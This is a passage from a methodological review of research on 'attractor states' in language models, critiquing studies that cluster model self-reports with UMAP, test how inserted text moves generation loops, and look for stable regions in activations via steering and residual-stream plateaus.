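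Alexander's own examples are less convincing because he chose them after the fact. He reports that Claude, when pressed, says it feels more female than male despite its male name, and he attributes this to the stereotype of a female secretary. He also notes that ChatGPT seems to be an exception, though the same stereotype should apply to it. Someone who picks the character after seeing the ending can match any ending to some character, so the match explains very little.

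A proper test would train several copies of one base model, each toward a different short list of traits. Before running any self-play, the researchers would ask people what else they expect of someone with those traits. They would then check whether the self-play conversations end with what people predicted. Work on the "Assistant Axis", a direction in activation space associated with the assistant character, studies the same question using the model's internal activations.

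## The view that the regions are produced by the prompt and the analysis

Asking whether a region comes from the model or its training data makes sense only if the region would still appear with a different prompt and a different analysis. The third view holds that many regions would not. One study is a good test case because its write-up describes each step of the search, and almost every step could have created the result.

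### Bricknell's map of DeepSeek V3

In *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026), a post on LessWrong, Adam Bricknell set out to map the attractor states of a single model. He compares them to the gravity wells that keep planets in orbit, since he expects responses to settle into a region and resist a push, up to a point. He worked in six steps:

1. He took the 1,000 longest conversations from LMSYS, a public collection of people's chats with language models, on the assumption that long conversations would steer a model into unusual states.
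2. He gave each conversation to DeepSeek V3, which he chose because it has fewer guardrails.
3. He ended each one with the probe prompt "Deeply feel into which part of you which is most alive right now", and invited an answer in words or sounds.
4. He turned the answers into text embeddings with an encoder from OpenAI.
5. He reduced the embeddings to 50 dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that shortens vectors while trying to keep neighbouring points together.
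6. He looked for clusters in the reduced data with four methods.

All four methods found five clusters. Bricknell took this as a sign that the clusters were "real" and, tentatively, that they were attractors. He cautioned that the five clusters don't cover all the states DeepSeek might have and that an answer may not correspond to any distinct state inside the model.

Each conversation produced only one answer, so the clusters, like the lighthouse stories, can't show a pull toward any region. More fundamentally, the five groups may not exist outside the procedure that found them.

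### What a kappa of 0.505 means

Bricknell also tested whether he could predict an answer's cluster from the conversation before it. He embedded the conversations with the same OpenAI encoder, trained a logistic regression classifier on 500 of them and tested it on the other 500. Over 20 random splits, the mean kappa was 0.505.

Kappa compares a classifier's accuracy with the accuracy it would reach by chance:

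κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of correct predictions, and pₑ is the share that would be correct if the predictions were unrelated to the true clusters. With five equal clusters, pₑ is 0.2, so a kappa of 0.505 means that pₒ = 0.2 + 0.505 × 0.8 = 0.604, or about 60% correct, compared with 20% by chance. But if one cluster held 60% of the conversations and the others 10% each, and the predictions came in the same proportions, 40% would be correct by chance and the same kappa would mean about 70% correct.

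Bricknell hopes that predictions like these could screen out prompts that would put a model into a dangerous state. But the predictions could reach the same score without any such state, because the topic of a conversation can shape both its embedding and the answer that follows. He himself notes that a person reading a conversation could often guess the cluster.

Of the five clusters, one was labelled "non-english", and Bricknell traces another, "sensual / embodied", to the roughly 20% of conversations that bordered on pornography. Suppose that each cluster holds a fifth of the conversations, and that a classifier can recognise only sexual content and foreign languages. It would get those two clusters right, which is 40% of the total, and guess at random among the other three, getting a third of the remaining 60% right. Its accuracy would be 60%, for a kappa of 0.50. The real clusters are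 surely less tidy, but two obvious features of the text, sexual content and language, could account for nearly the whole score.

Ko and Geiping define attractor behaviour as a stable set of behaviours that doesn't depend on the topic, and Bricknell's clusters haven't been shown to meet that definition. As a baseline, he could predict the cluster from the language and a one-word topic label, then add the conversation's embedding. If kappa barely rises, the classifier has learned little except what the conversation was about.

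### The conversations and the encoder

The sensual cluster also depends on the choice of conversations. It would probably have disappeared with 1,000 long programming sessions, even with the same model. When a commenter asked how the answers would look after ordinary text, Bricknell replied that he had meant to choose ordinary conversations, but was sure that his sample wasn't representative.

Bricknell found no sensual cluster when he repeated the procedure on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. If the conversations alone determined the clusters, Gemini should have had one, as DeepSeek did. He suggests that DeepSeek's looser guardrails on explicit content made the difference, which is plausible. So the model does affect the clusters, though a rule about explicit content is much more ordinary than a settled state.

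At least one of the five regions, the "non-english" cluster, seems to come from the encoder grouping answers by language. When a commenter asked whether the cluster was just the answers in other languages, Bricknell confirmed that it was and agreed that translating them would be a good idea. If DeepSeek expressed the same feeling in Spanish and in English, the two answers could therefore land in different clusters.

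Bricknell proposes matching the encoder to the model, for example by using Gemini's embeddings for Gemini's answers. That might improve the predictions, but it would be more useful to repeat the analysis with an unrelated encoder, as Ko and Geiping did for their debates.

### The wording of the probe

A request to feel deeply into what is most alive is likely to produce emotional or bodily language after almost any conversation. One commenter thought the probe was strongly influencing the results and proposed repeating the study with a very different one, such as "Describe your current processing state" or a request for the first word or picture the model thinks of. If the clusters disappeared, the commenter argued, Bricknell would have mapped how the conversations interact with a request for self-report, not the model's "internal terrain".

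Bricknell replied, "I like this!", but his public comments up to 24 March 2026 don't mention a result. In another reply, he guessed that the answers in his study would stand apart from other text because they all answer the question of how the model feels. He thereby conceded part of the objection, since his guess means the question alone can create a region.

To run the test, a researcher would put both probes after the same 1,000 conversations, cluster each probe's answers separately and compare the two groupings using the adjusted Rand index. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. The researcher would also need to compare two runs of the same probe, because random sampling alone changes some answers. If the two probes agreed nearly as much as the two runs, the probe's wording could not be the main cause of the groupings. The conversation's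 topic still could be, because a sexual conversation might lead to a sensual answer under either probe.

Nobody seems to have published this test, but there is good evidence that models' descriptions of themselves change with the wording of the prompt. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026 conference paper) reports over two million responses from 25 open models to two standard personality questionnaires. The models rated 71 statements from 1 to 5. The researchers tested 250 orderings of the statements and 100 paraphrases of each one. They ran most of the experiments at temperature 0 so that random sampling would not cause the variation.

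Changing the order alone shifted the scores. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the ratings had standard deviations above 0.3. Paraphrasing added significantly to the variation from reordering in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but had no clear extra effect in the 19 smaller ones.

The answers may be arbitrary because questions about human life make no sense for a chatbot. Tosato and colleagues tested this by rewriting the statements, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". The ratings varied about as much as before.

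Ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 if nine in ten are 4 and the tenth is 5. Variation that small wouldn't mix up five well-separated clusters. But the paraphrases kept the meaning of each statement, and the models could choose only among five numbers. A question about feelings and a question about processing differ in meaning, and both are open-ended, so the answers can vary far more.

A prompt can also make self-descriptions more uniform. When Tosato and colleagues told models to answer as a Buddhist monk, their ratings varied less than when they answered as the ordinary assistant. So when a study takes consistent answers as a sign of an inner state, the consistency may instead come from the role that the prompt suggests.

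The same issue came up on the Hugging Face forum, where a user had written a prompt about "gravity wells" and "self-organization" and thought it changed how models process text. A reply in *LLM "curving" via prompting* suggested comparing the prompt with one that used only its physics vocabulary. If the two produced similar output, the vocabulary would be the likely cause. The reply also treated a model's account of its own workings as more output, not as evidence of the mechanism. The equivalent control for Bricknell's study would be a probe that asks for raw, living, bodily language about something other than the model, such as a house.

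### How UMAP separates points

UMAP first connects each point to its k nearest neighbours and gives each connection a weight:

v = exp(−(d − ρ)/σ)

Here d is the distance to the neighbour and ρ is the distance to the point's nearest neighbour. UMAP chooses the scale σ for each point so that the point's weights add up to log₂ k, about 3.9 for k = 15 neighbours. It then merges the two directions of each connection and arranges the points in the smaller space by pulling connected points together and pushing unconnected ones apart.

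Each answer's nearest neighbour gets a weight of 1, however far away it is. An answer unlike all the others is therefore linked to its nearest neighbour as strongly as an answer with many similar answers around it.

The formula also discards information about how distinct the groups are. Suppose answers in the same group are 1 to 2 units apart and answers in different groups are at least 5 units apart. If every distance grows by 100, answers in the same group are 101 to 102 units apart and the rest are at least 105, so the groups hardly stand out. But ρ also grows by 100, so d − ρ and all the weights stay the same. UMAP builds the same network of connections in both cases and will tend to show the same clear clusters.

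*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves a similar result for t-SNE, an older method of the same family. Any well-clustered t-SNE plot could also have come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. The paper also reports that many real high-dimensional datasets have nearly equal distances between points, which makes their t-SNE plots unstable.

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) show the same problem experimentally in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*. They drew 500 points from two overlapping groups and ran t-SNE on them. Depending on the settings, t-SNE either pushed the points in the overlap to the edges of two tight clusters or broke the data into many small pieces. They found similar patterns in related methods. If DeepSeek's answers ranged smoothly from calm to excited, distortions like these could make them look like separate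 moods. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that t-SNE and especially UMAP cut a continuous path into fragments in data on developing brain cells.

The random choices UMAP makes also affect the clusters. *One note in three* (2026) used UMAP to group findings about the notes that AI scribes write for doctors. Three runs that differed only in the random seed gave 17, 20 and 21 clusters, with an average adjusted Rand index of 0.727. Across 24 combinations of settings, the number of clusters ranged from 17 to 54. *TriTopic* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.72 between runs of standard text-clustering software. According to *ibUMAP* (2026), the clusters can change while the overall layout stays much the same, so the layout isn't a reliable guide to whether the clusters are stable.

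UMAP can also help find groups that really exist. *Using UMAP for Clustering*, part of the documentation for the standard software, umap-learn, gives an example with images of handwritten digits. A density-based method assigned only 17% of the images to a cluster without UMAP and 99% with it, and the clusters found with UMAP matched the true digits with an adjusted Rand index of 0.92. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues, 2022) also reports large improvements on several datasets and attributes them to the same property, that both steps of UMAP make clusters easier to separate.

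In those examples, the researchers could check the result because they knew the true groups. A clean separation is much harder to interpret when nobody knows them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) clustered the activations of a network that decodes radio signals. With UMAP, the analysis gave 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, it gave 139 clusters that were easier to interpret.

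Bricknell's case falls between these. He kept 50 dimensions, which can preserve more of the original structure than a two-dimensional plot does, and five large clusters are probably more stable than 20 small ones. But he had only 1,000 answers, and the original *UMAP* (2018) paper warns that the algorithm can find structure in noise, particularly in small samples. His write-up doesn't report the number of neighbours or any repeat with a different seed.

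### Four methods on the same data

Bricknell's main argument for the clusters is that four methods, which work in different ways, all gave five clusters. DBSCAN joins points that have enough neighbours within a chosen distance. BIC-GMM fits the data with several bell-shaped clouds and penalises each extra cloud. The silhouette and Davies–Bouldin scores rate clusterings produced by another method, so a researcher tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the number that scores best.

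But all four worked on the same UMAP output, so their agreement is evidence that the transformed data have five groups. It is much weaker evidence that the original embeddings do.

The silhouette score shows why. For each point, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. Suppose that a is 0.9 and b is 1.0 in the original embeddings. The score is then 0.1, which means that the clusters barely separate. If UMAP draws each cluster together so that a falls to 0.2 while b stays at 1.0, the score rises to 0.8, although the answers are exactly the same.

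Two methods can also find five clusters each but group the answers differently, so Bricknell would need to compare the clusters' members as well as their number. The labels for his prediction test came from another method, k-means, which works best on round clusters. The umap-learn *Frequently Asked Questions* calls k-means "a poor choice" after UMAP, whose clusters are often not round.

### Checks that would rule out the method

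A region can survive one change and still depend on something else, so each possible source needs its own check.

| Possible source | Check | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe prompt | Ask a very different question after the same conversations | The same conversations group together |
| Topic and language | Translate the answers and analyse each topic separately | The same groups appear within each topic |
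| Choice of conversations | Draw a new random sample | The same groups return |
| Encoder | Use an unrelated encoder, or have people sort the answers blind | Most answers stay in the same groups |
| UMAP | Change the seed and settings, and cluster the full embeddings | The groups stay largely the same |
| Clustering method | Run the whole procedure on artificial data without clusters | It rarely finds groups as clear as the real ones |

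The last check uses random data as a control, much as a search for glitch tokens uses control tokens. A researcher generates 1,000 random vectors from a single cloud with the same average and the same spread in each direction as the real embeddings, then puts them through UMAP and the four methods. The researcher does this 99 times. If none of the artificial datasets has clusters as clear as the real ones, the chance of getting clusters that clear from data without any is about 1%.

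These checks take little extra work, since most of them reuse the same answers. *Much of Geospatial Web Search Is Beyond Traditional GIS* (2026), a study of search queries, ran its ten best settings with six seeds each and kept the one whose results were both good and consistent across seeds.

However, clustering the full embeddings can miss clusters that are real. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) points out that a dataset can have a poor silhouette score even when a method like UMAP lays it out well. If Bricknell's clusters disappeared without UMAP, that would be a reason for doubt but wouldn't prove that UMAP had created them. The artificial data would be a better test.

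On present evidence, the third view explains much of Bricknell's map. Language accounts for one cluster and the choice of conversations for much of another, while the other three haven't been publicly shown to pass any of these checks. The view explains far less of what has been found without this kind of analysis. Hamilton and Mimno found the lighthouses by counting words, so no encoder or clustering method could have produced them, and none of their five requests mentioned the sea. The prompt still matters, because they asked only for stories, but it can't explain why the keeper is so often called Elias. GPT-5.2 also kept building systems in self-play when the subject was changed to climbing, and readers could see this in the transcripts without embeddings.

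## Whether a settled conversation returns after it is disturbed

GPT-5.2 still built systems when a system prompt prohibited it. But the prompt was there from the first turn, so the experiment didn't test whether a settled conversation returns after it is disturbed.

### The disturbance test

The basic design is to let a loop settle, insert some text and compare the result with an undisturbed twin. Kaplanski starts three runs from the same opening with the same settings. Runs A and B continue undisturbed for 30 steps, while run Z receives the inserted text halfway through. He then assigns the texts to regions and calculates five rates:

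- Raw switching is how often Z finishes in a different region from A.
- The stochastic floor is how often A and B finish in different regions.
- The net effect is raw switching minus the floor.
- Lasting escape is how often Z leaves its region at the insertion and is still outside it at the end.
- Capture is how often Z leaves its region at the insertion and finishes in the region where it first landed.

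The net effect, which is raw switching minus the floor, is smaller than the share of runs that the insertion moves. Suppose the insertion sends a share m of runs to regions where undisturbed runs never finish, and has no effect on the rest. If the floor, the share of runs that switch without the insertion, is f, then raw switching is m + (1 − m)f and the net effect is m(1 − f). With a floor of 35%, the net effect can't exceed 65 percentage points, even if the insertion moves every run.

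Whether a run returns also depends on the size of the push. Under the map x²(3 − 2x), a run that has settled at 0 returns after a push to 0.3, since the next values are 0.216, 0.120 and 0.040. After a push to 0.6, the next values are 0.648, 0.716 and 0.803, and the run approaches 1. The second run has crossed into another basin, but 0 is still an attractor. A good test therefore uses pushes of several sizes, including some small ones.

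### Instructions that keep a loop in place

Some loops stay in one region mainly because the instruction tells them to. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* describes two 50-step loops that both started from a sentence about music connecting people. At each step, a small DeepSeek model wrote a new sentence that replaced the last.

When instructed to make a sentence slightly more fluent while keeping exactly the same meaning, the model produced consecutive sentences with similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, where 1 means the same. Their similarity to the opening sentence levelled off near 0.75. When instructed to summarise the sentence and negate its main idea, the model produced consecutive sentences with similarities mostly between 0.2 and 0.6. Their similarity to the opening sentence stayed mostly below 0.2, and a clustering method found no stable region.

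The paper concludes that the instruction, not the model, controls whether a loop converges or wanders, but the experiment used only one model, so it can't separate their effects. Kaplanski ran a similar summarise-and-negate loop on GPT-4o mini and classed it as "absorbing", meaning it collapsed into a narrow range of outputs. The clustering method also counts a region only if each sentence closely resembles the one before it, so a loop that alternated perfectly between a statement and its negation would appear to have no region.

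The experimenter didn't disturb either loop. If someone had replaced the sentence about music with one about football, an instruction to preserve the meaning would presumably have kept the loop on football. The strictest clustering setting split the rewriting run into five successive clusters, which looks more like slow drift than settling at a fixed point.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found a more definite pattern in repeated paraphrasing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, they had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round, a model produced ten candidates, and the most probable became the next input. The loops tended to alternate between two wordings, so round 9 looked much like round 7.

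Wang and colleagues measured this by edit distance, d, which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for completely different ones. If Tᵢ is the text after round i, their periodicity score is

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

GPT-4o mini scored 0.83, and Llama 3 70B, which had a relatively weak cycle, scored 0.60. A loop that repeated one sentence would also score 1, but comparisons of every pair of rounds showed that even rounds resembled one another and odd rounds formed a separate group.

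The cycle depends partly on always choosing the most probable candidate. When Wang and colleagues chose at random among the candidates, the cycle weakened. A higher temperature made the paraphrases more varied but didn't remove the alternation, and raising it further produced nonsense.

They also disturbed the loops by editing 5% of the text after every round.

| Edit after each round | Periodicity score |
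|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.73 |
| Insert or delete words at random | 0.66 |
| Swap words | 0.62 |

Wang and colleagues see the small effect of synonyms as a sign of a strong pull. But the score could stay high without any pull. Take the map 1 − x, which cycles but has no attractor, and add a small nudge e at every step, so that xₜ₊₁ = 1 − xₜ + eₜ. Two steps later,

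xₜ₊₂ = xₜ − eₜ + eₜ₊₁

The periodicity score would be high because values two steps apart differ by only two small nudges. Over many steps, the nudges add up and the run drifts from its original cycle, which a comparison of round 5 with round 15 would reveal. A cleaner test would edit the text once, run the loop without further edits and check whether the old pair of wordings returns.

There is some evidence that the undisturbed loops converge. Over the 15 rounds, the models gave new paraphrases increasingly high probabilities, and the ten candidates became more alike. But each source text still has its own cycle, because a paraphrase has to keep the meaning. Starting the loop from several human paraphrases of the same sentence would show whether they all lead to the same two wordings.

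### Passing the text between models

In one variation, Wang and colleagues had four models from three developers (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) take turns paraphrasing the text, and the two-step cycle persisted. It also persisted when they picked one of four differently worded instructions at random in each round.

Llama gave the paraphrases rising probabilities even when other models had written them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the cycle reflects forms of text that many models favour and isn't confined to one model's parameters. In Ko and Geiping's mixed debates, however, most of the distance between models remained. The task may explain the different results, because a debate leaves much more room for a model's own style than a paraphrase does.

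The cycle comes partly from the task. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, so the model can't keep repeating one sentence, and the shortest possible cycle alternates between two wordings. When Wang and colleagues also showed the same models the previous paraphrase and required the new one to differ from both that and the input, the cycle grew to three steps.

### How far inserted text moves a loop

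Kaplanski ran the most direct disturbance test. In his main experiment, GPT-4o mini continued a text for 30 steps under an append rule, with its memory limited to the latest 12,000 characters. He tested eight doses (amounts of inserted text), with 200 runs each. He defined the regions by embedding the last 4,000 characters at each step, reducing the embeddings to ten dimensions and grouping them into 12 clusters with k-means. The table gives six of the doses.

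| Inserted tokens | Raw switching | Net effect (points) | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 | 7.0% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 | 9.0% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 | 13.0% |
| 300 | 65.5% | 30.8 | 14.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 | 16.0% |

Raw switching reaches 50% at about 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences, but this overstates how fragile the conversations are because undisturbed twins already finish apart 34.7% of the time. At 400 tokens the net effect is 32.3 points, which by the formula above means that the disturbance moved about half of the runs (0.323/0.653). Kaplanski's standard for a net half-effect is 50 points, which would require moving 77% of them.

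Kaplanski's 95% interval for the floor, 31.0% to 38.6%, is too narrow. It is based on 600 ordered pairs of undisturbed runs, which count each pair twice, as A with B and as B with A. Using the 300 different pairs widens the interval to about 29% to 40%, and it should be wider still because the pairs share runs.

Off-topic text had little effect. In a smaller pilot, 20 to 400 tokens of it produced raw switching rates of 22% to 26%, no higher than the floor. An interruption alone is therefore not enough to change the loop.

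The best evidence on whether runs return comes from the 400-token insertions. Of the 200 runs, 131 stayed in their region at the insertion and 69 left it. By the end, 13 of those 69 had returned, 32 were in the region where they first landed and 24 were somewhere else. In Milnor's terms, the 131 runs that stayed suggest stability. Returning runs would be evidence of attraction, but only 19% of those that left came back in the 14 steps available. Some of the others may have crossed into another basin, as in the push to 0.6, so the return rate after much smaller insertions would be more informative.

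### Whether memory makes the change last

Kaplanski repeated the experiment with a loop that kept its full history. Lasting escape reached 53% at 400 tokens and 79% at 1,500, then stayed between 74% and 78% at higher doses. The loop with clipped memory reached about 36% at 400 tokens, the highest dose he tried for it, compared with 53% for the full-history loop at the same dose. Comparing that 36% with the 75–80% mixes the effect of memory with the effect of a larger dose.

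Even that gap is uncertain, because the 36% escape rate doesn't match the count above. In that count, 32 runs were in their new region and 24 were elsewhere, so 56 of 200 runs escaped, or 28%. A rate of 36% would mean 72 escapes, but only 69 runs left their region at all. The 36% may come from a separate clustering of the same runs.

Kaplanski attributes the return to the clipped loop losing the inserted text within 10 to 15 steps. His figures don't support this at 400 tokens. The text reached about 10,000 characters by step 15, so it grew by roughly 670 characters a step. The 14 steps after the insertion would add about 9,300 characters to the insertion's 1,600, for a total of 10,900. The whole insertion should therefore still be within the last 12,000 characters when the run ends, and the loop should have lost only text from before it.

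At this dose, the jump rates also differ, with 34.5% of runs leaving their region in the clipped experiment and 68% in the full-history experiment. The rates should be about equal, because both loops hold the same text at the moment of insertion. If Kaplanski fitted the clusters separately for each experiment, different boundaries could explain much of the difference. Among the runs that left, the share still outside at the end was nearly equal, at 81% with clipping and 78% without. Memory may well matter, but showing this would require using the same clusters for both loops and running the clipped loop at 1,500 tokens.

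At high doses, a run also leaves its region nearly automatically at the insertion. An insertion of 1,500 tokens is about 6,000 characters long, and the embedding covers only the last 4,000, so it reflects only the inserted text. Lasting escape then depends almost entirely on whether the run ends in a different region from the one it occupied at step 14. Undisturbed runs can do this too, so the 75–80% needs its own baseline, which is the share of undisturbed runs that do so.

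### The dip at high doses

In the full-history loop, capture rose to 51% of runs with 1,500 tokens of inserted text, fell to 32% with 2,000 and rose again to 41% with 3,000. Kaplanski first considered whether the make-up of the inserted text caused the dip at 2,000 tokens, but a control that varied the make-up produced almost the same dip.

About half of the dip came from the timing of the measurement. The region recorded at the insertion is that of the inserted text, because the model has not yet responded. When Kaplanski recorded the region three steps later, the gap between the middle dose and the average of the other two shrank from 14 points to 6.5.

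Kaplanski also continued the runs for another 50 steps, using the original clusters. Capture at the three doses was then 53%, 46% and 46%, and the gap was 3.9 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. He designed this check after seeing the dip, and 100 runs per dose are too few to rule out a small real dip. But the result suggests that 30 steps are too few to conclude that a pattern like this is permanent.

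Around half of the longer runs were in the region of the inserted text 64 steps after the insertion, so many loops don't return even when they have plenty of time. However, the inserted text was still in their history, so the disturbance never completely ended.

### Why overwriting makes switching automatic

If an experimenter replaces an output with other text under a replace rule, that text becomes the next state, whatever the model does. In Kaplanski's pilots, this overwriting changed the final region in 94% to 100% of runs, and he warns against reading this as evidence of weak attractors.

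He therefore tried a gentler version, in which the model sees the inserted text for one step but its own output becomes the next state. The table gives raw switching, with 50 runs per figure. In the append loop, "overwritten" means the inserted text replaced one output and stayed in the history.

| Loop | Inserted tokens | Overwritten | Shown for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, append | 80 | 54% | 40% |
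| Continue, append | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, replace | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Paraphrase, replace | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, replace | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, replace | 200 | 92% | 12% |

Showing the text for one step had a much smaller effect, perhaps none. The append loop's 36% and 40% are close to its floor of 35%. The replace loops have no comparable floor, since the controls in these experiments switched in 0% of runs. Zero can't be the real floor, at least in the append loop, where undisturbed twins finish apart about a third of the time. Kaplanski presumably compared each control with itself. He attributes the differences between the three loops to how quickly each erases the text, but the loops could also have different floors.

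The overwriting results are still useful because overwriting changes the state immediately, but the loop could still return to where it had settled. For example, the map x/2 + 1 returns to 2 from any value, even after its state is overwritten with 10. If a replace loop had one attractor that drew in every text, its runs would also return after overwriting. More than 90% finished somewhere else, so where these loops finish depends heavily on the text they start from.

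### Dialogue and the limits of the measurements

Dialogue is the closest of Kaplanski's loops to self-play. One copy of the model played a curious user and the other a helpful assistant. With off-topic text inserted, the raw switching rate was 70% at 20 tokens and 58% at 400, with 50 runs per dose. Kaplanski interprets this as fragility at low doses. But an effect of the inserted text should grow with the dose, and the switching rate fell, if it changed at all. If undisturbed dialogues also end in different states about 60% of the time, the inserted text had no effect. The 35% floor can't be used to check this, because it comes from the append loop.

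The regions are also harder to identify in dialogue. Kaplanski trained a classifier to predict the final region from step 10, then tested it on kinds of prompts it hadn't seen. It was right 73% of the time for the append loop but only 34% for dialogue. These measurements are therefore least reliable for dialogue, the loop that most resembles the "spiritual bliss" conversations.

The rates depend on how outputs are clustered into regions. At 400 tokens in the clipped loop, capture was 10% with four clusters, 16% with twelve and 39.5% with a density-based method. It was 27% when Kaplanski judged each run by its latest output alone. All four rates are below 50%, so the conclusion that capture was uncommon is more reliable than any single figure.

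The work is also a preprint by a single author. It tests two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and, in a partial repeat, GPT-4.1 nano. The main experiment has only five families of prompts, so the 95% interval for the 40-token estimate runs from 8.5 to 242 tokens. Kaplanski has published the code and the runs, so other researchers can recalculate the floors and apply one set of clusters throughout.

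### Whether the attractor belongs to the model or the loop

If stability also depends on how much history a loop keeps, then the attractor belongs to the combination of model, instruction, update rule and memory. The best evidence is that the paraphrase cycle went from two steps to three when the loop kept one more text in memory. Kaplanski's comparison of clipped and full histories supports the same conclusion but is less reliable.

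In the equation for a slight bias over many turns, xₜ₊₁ = kxₜ + b, any disturbance is multiplied by k each turn. If a long history carries 95% of the tone forward (k = 0.95), 49% of a disturbance remains after 14 turns, and a 30-step experiment could easily miss the return. If a short history carries only half forward (k = 0.5), almost nothing remains after 14 turns. A short memory would therefore make a loop return faster, though to a weaker version of the same tendency. Kaplanski points out that a loop with a short memory is harder to redirect permanently, but also harder to correct once it has drifted.

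His three main loops can't separate these influences, because the loop that appends text also uses a different instruction from the two that replace it. A better design would test each instruction with both appending and replacing, with short and long memories, on models from several developers.

To test this on Claude's "spiritual bliss", an experimenter would let two copies talk until they reached the blissful state, then insert a message about an ordinary subject, such as a spreadsheet. The conversation would run for at least 50 more turns, alongside copies of the same conversation without the inserted message. In half of the conversations the models would see the full transcript, and in the other half only the last few turns. If they returned to the blissful state with the full transcript, they could just be imitating their earlier messages. If they also returned when they could no longer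 see the blissful messages, the model itself would have to be causing the return.

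## Whether activations inside the network show matching regions

If copies of Claude returned to the blissful state without seeing their earlier messages, we would still need to find what inside the model brings them back. Researchers have looked for regions of activations that could do this in open models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

Good evidence that a stable output region has a counterpart in the activations would have three parts. Prompts that lead to the same content should produce similar activations, even if they share few words. Changing those activations slightly should leave the output unchanged, but moving them into or out of the region should change the content. Similar activations alone are weak evidence, because prompts about the same subject, like the questions about Tolkien's characters and places, also produce similar activations.

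### Pushing a model in a chosen direction

In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation of each token is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each of the 32 layers adds its result to this vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Vechtomova, French and colleagues, in *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, give a typical recipe for steering it. They start with n pairs of passages that describe similar scenes with and without some quality, xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻, and average the differences between their activations h:

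u = (1/n) Σ (h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)), d = u/|u|

Dividing by the length |u| gives d a length of 1, so that it has only a direction. While the model writes, they add d to the activation of each new token at one layer, with strength α:

h → h + αd

In an invented example where activations have only two numbers, suppose passages about lighthouses average (3, 1) and matching passages about other buildings average (1, 1). The difference is u = (2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives d = (1, 0). If a token's activation is (0.5, 2), steering with a strength of 4 changes it to (4.5, 2). The choice of pairs determines what the direction means. If every lighthouse passage is also melancholy, d will partly represent melancholy, and adding it may produce sad stories without a lighthouse.

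The strength of the steering also matters. Vechtomova and colleagues wanted dreamlike prose in the manner of the film directors Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch. At layer 13, strengths from 2 to 6 made the prose more literary but no stranger, while strengths of 7.5 to 8 made it strange and incoherent. The effect of constant steering also built up and ended in repetition, so they reduced the strength to zero over the first 200 tokens. Anyone who uses steering to look for attractors has to allow for this, because strong steering may itself cause the repetition.

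### Plateaus in the residual stream

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested whether small changes to a model's activations leave its output unchanged. For a pair of prompts, they recorded the last token's activations after the first layer, A and B. They then reran the first prompt, replacing A with A + t(B − A) for 50 values of t between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final activations moved.

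One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". In Qwen2-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, the output hardly changed near either end and changed sharply in between. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Later work calls them activation plateaus, which avoids confusion with stable output regions.

Applying the map x²(3 − 2x) a few times has a similar effect. Five steps take 0.4 to 0.03 and 0.6 to 0.97, so values on the same side of 0.5 end close together, while a small change that crosses 0.5 makes a large difference to the result.

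Training creates the plateaus. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the jump grew steeper as training went on. Janiak and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that the jump was also steeper in larger models.

But the plateaus seem to depend more on the predicted next word than on the subject. Both prompts in the example describe the same house, and they fall on different plateaus because the model predicts "quiet" after one and "a" after the other. A story about a lighthouse takes hundreds of such predictions, so a plateau at one token couldn't keep the whole story on one theme.

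The evidence that similar prompts share a plateau is also incomplete. Prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust" gave nearly straight lines, which Janiak and colleagues take as a sign that both lie in one region. But the graphs show output distance as a share of the total, so every line runs from 0 to 1 even if the output barely changes. Models with random weights, which have no plateaus, also give straight lines. The actual distances would show whether the two prompts share a plateau, because their outputs should then be nearly the same.

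Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Google's Gemma. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found plateaus in six models from different families, including Gemma 2 9B. They rotated an activation at an early layer toward a chosen direction, without changing its length, and recorded how far they had to rotate it before the activations near the end of the network changed substantially.

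Some of their directions stood for concepts. For gender, for example, they compared at least 30 pairs like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They wanted to know whether a push along one such direction breaks the plateau sooner than a mixture of two. Let a and b be the two parts of a mixed push, each divided by the size that breaks the plateau by itself. They model the breaking point as

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

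If p is 2, only the total size of the push matters, but if p is higher, a push that mixes two directions has to be larger than a push along one of them to have the same effect. For wealth and gender, p was 2.40. It averaged about 2.3 for concept directions, compared with about 2 for random ones.

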